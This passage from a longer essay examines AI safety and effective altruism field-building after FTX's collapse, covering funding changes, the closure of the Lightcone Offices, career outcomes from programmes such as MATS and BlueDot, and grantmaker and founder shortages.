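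The Atlas Fellowship, the scholarship programme for high-school students, closed only partly because of funding. Open Philanthropy kept supporting it after the collapse. It gave Atlas another $1.8 million in December 2022, during the pause, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support* (2022), and later recommended a further $2 million. Atlas nevertheless announced in November 2023 that it would run no more programmes. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), Vollmer explained that he had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year but now thought funders were unlikely to pay for that. He also judged that the programme had succeeded less than he first hoped, and he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. Those last two reasons would have applied even with a generous funder.

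### Whether the funding overhang disappeared

In early 2023 Todd estimated that the capital available to EA had fallen about threefold since the previous summer. He did not rerun his 2021 model of the funding overhang, so the table below illustrates the effect of changing only the capital in that model. It also shows a smaller fall, because *Questioning the new “EA is funding constrained” narrative* describes a presentation in which the loss of FTX alone removed almost half of committed funds.

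| Fall in capital | Capital left | Yearly payout at 2% | Yearly payroll | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2021) | $50 billion | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million |
| One half | $25 billion | $500 million | $225 million | $275 million |
| Two thirds | $16.7 billion | $333 million | $225 million | $108 million |

With two thirds of the capital gone, the overhang falls by 86% but remains positive, at slightly less than the $125 million figure Todd gave for 2015. Money is still more plentiful than people on this model, which seems hard to reconcile with a fund that could not pay for grants it had approved.

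Part of the explanation is that the model omits some costs. CEARCH found that EA organisations spend about 58% of their budgets on salaries, 8% on other staff costs and 35% on everything else. If the $225 million covers salaries and other staff costs, the organisations need about $340 million in total, which is more than the $333 million payout. In 2021 the same correction would still have left an overhang of about $660 million. Even after the fall, donors willing to spend 3% of their capital a year could restore a surplus, so the answer also depends on how patient donors are. The model shows that the very large surplus behind the 2022 expansion had gone by 2023, but it cannot establish whether money or people were scarcer that year.

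Todd thought that an additional dollar was worth about twice as much as in mid-2022. He thought the funding bar had doubled rather than tripled because donors would also give money in future. At the earlier illustrative value of $1 million per additional researcher, a retreat costing $200 a head would now need a 1 in 2,500 chance per attendee of producing one, up from 1 in 5,000. The ML Safety Scholars course would have to produce about one additional researcher per run, up from one every two runs.

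### Lower trust as a separate reason

Todd also lowered his estimate of what EA community building achieves. He had learned from FTX's collapse that the movement could attract people who were ambitious and reckless or dishonest, and that their colleagues were poor at recognising them. He had assumed that EA members were more trustworthy than average, and now wanted organisations to act as though they were not. One commenter on Beckstead and colleagues' letter had worked at Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and had clashed with Bankman-Fried perhaps more than anyone else there, but had liked him at first and noticed no warning signs. If character is that hard to judge, stronger boards and financial controls offer better protection than more careful recruitment.

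A larger community is worth less if its members cannot safely trust one another. Todd also expected growth to be harder because the brand was damaged and morale was low. He thought past community building looked much less cost-effective than it had before. The FTX fortune had supplied most of the benefit in MacAskill's 150-to-1 estimate. Todd concluded that 50% or more of the community-building efforts funded in 2022 plausibly should not be funded again.

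That proportion reflects both the concerns about trust and the higher funding bar. Open Philanthropy's bar alone would have excluded about 45% of its recent longtermist grant money. If community building had ranked about as well as other longtermist work, the shortage of money could have accounted for much of Todd's cut, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because one measures dollars and the other projects. Todd also limited his conclusion to efforts that gather people into a community, which left out academic field-building and the independent spread of ideas. He still thought a community devoted to doing good more effectively could work. Someone who runs a technical AI safety course can therefore accept most of his reasoning without concluding that the course should close.

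In May 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described how it had changed its advice. It had presented Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give, and now used him as a warning. It still thought many people underrated ambition in doing good, but it put more weight on ambition's downsides and said readers should generally limit possible harm before seeking large benefits. It slightly reduced its emphasis on joining the EA community and was still considering where to rank community building as a career.

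It also moved founding a new project from its list of priority careers to its list of options that are valuable but especially competitive. This partly reversed the advice of 2021 and 2022, when Todd and MacAskill had both wanted more people to start large projects. It made the change because funding had become scarcer and because so many new projects already existed that another typical one would add less. Neither reason depends on whether founders are honest. A new donor could end the funding shortage within months, but that wouldn't reduce the number of existing projects or resolve the worries about reckless ambition.

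To address the governance problem, Effective Ventures planned to split its projects into independent organisations over one or two years. A law firm it had hired to investigate found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud, but Effective Ventures still thought the collapse had exposed the drawbacks of keeping so many projects inside one legal structure.

### From EA outreach to specific causes

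If the problem was EA's community and brand, field-builders could recruit people directly into AI safety instead. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited MacAskill and senior colleagues, along with senior staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, to discuss this. The group met twice and then filled out an anonymous survey. On a scale where 5 meant keeping the existing balance and 10 meant moving all outreach to specific causes, answers generally ranged from 6 to 8, with one answer of 3. Seven of the eight members agreed that Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community-building generously, partly to learn whether it worked, and the other was neutral.

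Nearly all the members wanted funders to keep supporting EA group organisers. On average, they rated the damage to EA's brand at 4.5 out of 10. They agreed that the Centre for Effective Altruism should replace one of its three annual conferences with one about existential risk or AI, mainly as an experiment. Only three wanted every conference to focus on particular causes.

The group had no power to make decisions, and FTX was only one of the reasons for the discussion. AI was advancing rapidly and people outside EA were taking its risks more seriously, so there were more potential recruits who did not need EA to introduce them to the field. Open Philanthropy's longtermist community team had begun spending a larger share of its money on specific causes before the group met. CEARCH also noticed much greater interest in AI safety field-building outside EA in 2024. Lower confidence in EA community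 building was therefore partly a reason to fund a different kind of recruitment for AI safety, and not necessarily a reason to move the money into research.

An organiser from EA NYC, the movement's New York group, objected that none of the participants ran a local group. She feared that funders would dismantle organisations that had taken years to build and replace them with new ones, when the existing groups could run AI programmes themselves. CEARCH had a different complaint, which applies to recruitment under either name. It thought community building might be a less valuable use of money unless organisations could show outside evaluators that their work produced results, not just engagement. It also questioned the focus on university students and young professionals, since mid-career people already have more of the expertise and experience that direct work requires.

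## Whether growing the field helps, and the evidence since 2023

The funders who cut back after FTX collapsed were deciding whether field-building was worth the money, but some field-builders had begun to doubt that it did any good. In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, opened a shared workspace in Berkeley, California, for people concerned with AI risk and related causes. Lightcone closed it in March 2023, partly because its team feared the workspace might be making the world worse.

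### The argument for closing the Lightcone Offices

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) estimated that 500–600 people had used the offices, counting guests and party-goers. Lightcone spent about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors. Roughly 100 people had more or less permanent access, so the offices cost about $1,100 a month for each of them. Three research organisations had their main office there. Trainees from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, also worked there for a few months at a time.

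An office like this supports other people's work, so it does good only if that work is good for the world. Oliver Habryka had assumed that the EA and AI safety communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. By January 2023 he no longer trusted that assumption enough to keep helping them grow "pretty indiscriminately".

One reason was that people worried about AI seemed to have sped it up. Habryka thought these people and their ideas had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that safety researchers' work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, had made AI easier to sell and so attracted a great deal of investment. If he was right, a new recruit could easily do more to help AI companies than to improve safety.

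He and Ben Pace also thought that money and status had changed who joined and what people felt able to say. Pace saw more careerists. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or in how to get rewarded, because both kinds of newcomer asked similar questions. Influential people had asked Habryka to remove LessWrong posts, including some about OpenAI's attitude to safety, without first arguing against them. Habryka had also given in to pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the offices.

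Lightcone had little control over whom it was helping. Pace wrote that over the previous year he had decided whom to admit mostly by their standing in the community, for example whether they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. The offices therefore gave more to people the community already favoured, including some whose work he did not respect.

These are the impressions of two insiders. The claim about AI companies matters most and is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the safety community. Habryka said he was quite uncertain about it. He also suspected that some of his gloom was ordinary alienation from a social circle becoming more professional.

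Habryka wrote his long list of worries in October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. He later said the collapse had substantially strengthened his doubts, but he saw it as an extreme case of dishonesty and recklessness that were already common. The critics of spring 2022 had mostly objected to how EA spent its money, whereas Habryka doubted that the community should grow at all in its existing form.

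### Replies to the argument

One answer is to choose people better instead of closing. Lightcone later did something like this at its conference venue, Lighthaven. It charges for most things there, which its team says makes the social dynamics less sycophantic, and it gives permanent space to only 10–20 people, including its own staff. The team had concluded that it had invested in the wrong community, not that shared spaces were useless. But choosing people better depends on judging character, and many people had misjudged Bankman-Fried.

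Another answer is that safety research can outweigh the help that a programme gives to AI companies. A commenter on Asya Bergal's 2026 essay in defence of field-building illustrated this with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on safety, a programme that sends 500 people to each side changes the ratio of capabilities to safety workers from 10:1 to 7:1. A commenter from MATS said that about eight of its alumni go into safety jobs for every one who goes into a capabilities job, and guessed that one new safety researcher might offset as many as 100 capabilities researchers.

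The calculation assumes that safety research doesn't speed up AI, but Habryka complained that work on human feedback did. Another commenter similarly objected that techniques for controlling today's models may help companies build stronger ones without showing how to control the stronger ones. Job titles don't show who is causing this harm, because it might be someone with a safety job.

Critics and defenders also count different people as "the field". Anthropic employs safety researchers, but many more of its staff build and sell AI models. People who count the whole company as a product of field-building will see a movement that mostly accelerates AI, while those who count only the safety researchers will see one that mostly tries to make AI safer.

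In the 2026 discussion, Habryka still found it plausible that field-building had done more harm than good. But he argued that anyone who blames the movement for the AI companies must also credit it with its long public record of concern about AI, which people now draw on when deciding how to respond. Bergal thought that without the movement, the world would face the same risks with less understanding and little extra time. She also expected new recruits to speed up AI much less than earlier ones had, because so much outside money now goes into AI.

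Habryka had by then become more specific about which programmes he distrusted. He expected programmes to do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if they help others understand what is happening. A funder who accepts this should look at where a programme's graduates go before judging it by how many it produces.

### How much the field has grown

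The field kept growing after the collapse. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) estimated that it had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. The number in technical work rose from 300 to 600, and the number in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

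Some of the increase may come from better counting. About 290 of the 489 non-technical workers on his list were at organisations that already existed in 2022, so either those organisations had nearly tripled their non-technical staff or his earlier figure of 100 was too low. He also listed one group, Apart Research, twice. But an academic commented that many safety researchers don't belong to a safety organisation and so aren't on his list.

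The size of this growth does not show that field-building caused it. Four entries on McAleese's lists, with about 135 workers in total, are for British, European and American government bodies founded in 2023 or later. Rapid progress in AI probably did more to create those jobs than any fellowship. 80,000 Hours gives field-building much of the credit, but it also attributes part of the growth to the surge of interest after advances in language models.

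### What MATS and BlueDot found about their participants

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, traced the careers of the 342 people it had admitted to its 2022 alignment course. According to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*, 18 of them already worked on AI safety when they applied, and 123 did about two years later. Of the 105 who moved into the field, 85 had already wanted to. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

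The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. If it caused all 105 moves, each cost about £1,400. If it caused only 20, each cost about £7,500, and if it caused only five, £30,000. All three figures are low compared with a researcher's annual salary, so a cheap course can be a good use of money even if it caused few of the moves. But the calculation counts everyone who works in the field as a gain, however useful their work is.

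MATS is more selective and asks more of experienced researchers. In early to mid 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or the related field of AI control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. The first two groups make up 78% of respondents, but they would make up only about 36% of all alumni surveyed if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work. MATS received 123 responses to a 2025 survey, but warned that the sample was heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

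In 2023, Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving asked people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on AI and other catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers. Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that her team had funded among their four main influences. University groups came first, at 25%. The team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and respondents knew that a funder of those organisations was running the survey. The survey also left out anyone whom a student group had put off, so it can't show whether such groups repelled independent thinkers, as critics complained in 2022.

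### Why a job placement doesn't show impact

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got the job without the programme and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. If a graduate gets a job for which the second-best candidate was almost as strong, the programme can report a success, but the field has gained very little.

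MATS shows why the first condition is hard to check. In its 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. MATS may therefore be good at finding future researchers but add few new ones. Finding them still saves employers time, but that is a smaller benefit than adding a researcher.

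She proposes comparing applicants who were just above a programme's cut-off score with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so a difference in how many work on AI safety 18 months later would mostly reflect the programme's effect. The scores already exist and many careers are public, so the study wouldn't need to turn anyone away or delay a cohort. Most programmes are too small to give a clear answer alone and would have to pool their data.

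Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied that his programme aims mainly to get talented people into the field faster, and that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results. He also resisted a commenter's suggestion to admit strong applicants at random for one round, saying that mentors volunteer their time and would refuse to work with people they had not chosen. This is a reasonable objection to an experiment, but it does not apply to a study of past applicants.

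Someone who works with another programme, ML4Good, raised a better objection. They said that its three best participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off would not measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her answer is less convincing for founders of organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who started the research group Apollo Research after attending MATS, says Apollo would not exist without MATS. A founder also creates jobs instead of taking one that somebody else could have filled.

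The second condition depends on whether employers are short of the people programmes produce. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000–2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. That is about twice McAleese's count of the whole field in 2025, though some people attend several programmes. Żurek thinks the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers. If so, another junior researcher may add little.

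### Why the talent shortage returned

By late 2025 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was again saying it lacked people more than money. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025) wrote that its technical AI safety team had made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. The team had roughly tripled in size and judged that its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. A funder that spends more normally has to accept weaker projects, but Mendel thought the team had avoided this because new grantmakers found or created good projects that nobody had previously had time to pursue.

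He gave the example of a researcher who asked for $10,000 worth of computing. Mendel encouraged the researcher to plan something larger, and the eventual $1 million grant led to a startup that verifies software mathematically. Yet the team had only three people investigating grants, with about $47 million for each to handle. When Mendel took his job, the team had no other candidate left to offer it to.

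Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute is field-building, but it looks for people who already have rare skills.

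*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving's appeal for applicants, warned that each missing grantmaker usually left millions of dollars idle for another year. A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for another funder doubted that a lack of staff explained the unspent money, and named five organisations that could each use $10 million more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker said an organisation might have such a gap because it wanted other donors, because its extra plans fell below the funding bar, or because staff had not yet had time to look at them.

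Only the last of those reasons is a shortage of grantmakers. A project below the bar goes unfunded because the funder has better uses for the money, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many good proposals. Its statements about the shortage also come largely from job advertisements, which are meant to persuade people to apply. Still, a threefold rise in grants with no apparent fall in quality is better evidence than the funders' conversations Todd relied on in 2015, though the team judged the quality of its own grants.

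Founders seem scarce too. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Luke Muehlhauser (2025) wrote that most of the useful activities he could think of had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd partly blamed the funders. He said an influential 2022 memo against "mass movement building" had warned that rapid growth would dilute the field's quality. He added that AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year without apparent concern about this.

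In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) had himself accepted that programmes could produce more researchers than there were jobs, supply talent to AI companies, or bring in too many naive or deferential people. More grantmakers and founders would ease the first problem by creating jobs, but would not ease the other two.

Not every graduate is employable, even with the new shortage. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that people straight out of university had done well in generalist posts, but that the organisation could hire only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Another commenter noted that the four people given as examples had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. The grantmaker's point about managers is close to Todd's view in 2020 that EA lacked specific skills and people to train newcomers.

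### Whether Anthropic money could repeat 2022

Some of the field's current growth is preparation for money that has not arrived. A commenter on Bergal's essay expected donors from Anthropic to provide much more funding very soon, and wanted field-building to start immediately so that enough people would be ready to use it. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to expand before a possible wave of new donations, because hiring and planning take time, though in about September 2026 it still described the size and timing of that wave as unclear.

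As in 2022, the expected donors' wealth depends heavily on the value of one young company. But the Future Fund was spending FTX's money, while Coefficient Giving's main funding partner is still Good Ventures, whose fortune does not come from Anthropic. If the new donations never come, Coefficient Giving can still pay for the grants it has already made. A fall in Anthropic's value would reduce later gifts, but unlike FTX's bankruptcy, it would not by itself force charities to return earlier ones.

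Other funders could not easily fill the gap if Coefficient Giving had to cut back. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Organisations that have grown because of one large grant may therefore need money from Anthropic's donors just to stay the same size.

Anthropic's money also creates a conflict of interest that FTX's did not. Its donors will get richer if an AI company succeeds, while some of the groups that need funding exist to test or criticise AI companies. In 2023 Habryka wrote that he was only marginally better at judging the character of Anthropic's leaders than FTX's. Whatever one thinks of those leaders, more donors from elsewhere would reduce the field's dependence on Anthropic's money.

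People who change careers bear much of the risk when a donation fails to arrive, because they may struggle to return to the profession they left, while an organisation can cancel a vacancy. One commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that funders insure people who try to start field-building organisations. Those who failed and could not find another decent job would receive $2,000–5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $120,000–300,000 each. The commenter expected most to find work within months. The Future Fund made commitments that it could not keep, so such a promise would protect people only if the funder set the money aside in advance.

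### Whether AI agents weaken the case for training

Training takes time, and AI agents are taking on more of the research that trainees hope to do. A commenter on Asya Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of those who start AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

Others replied that this matters much less for policy and communication, and that many newcomers, including some university students, had done useful work within a year. The second reply made an exception for programmes aimed at high-school students. Fast AI progress is therefore a much stronger argument against programmes like the Atlas Fellowship than against helping an experienced engineer or official to change fields. It also makes a year of a mentor's time harder to justify, because the trainee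 has fewer years left in which to contribute.
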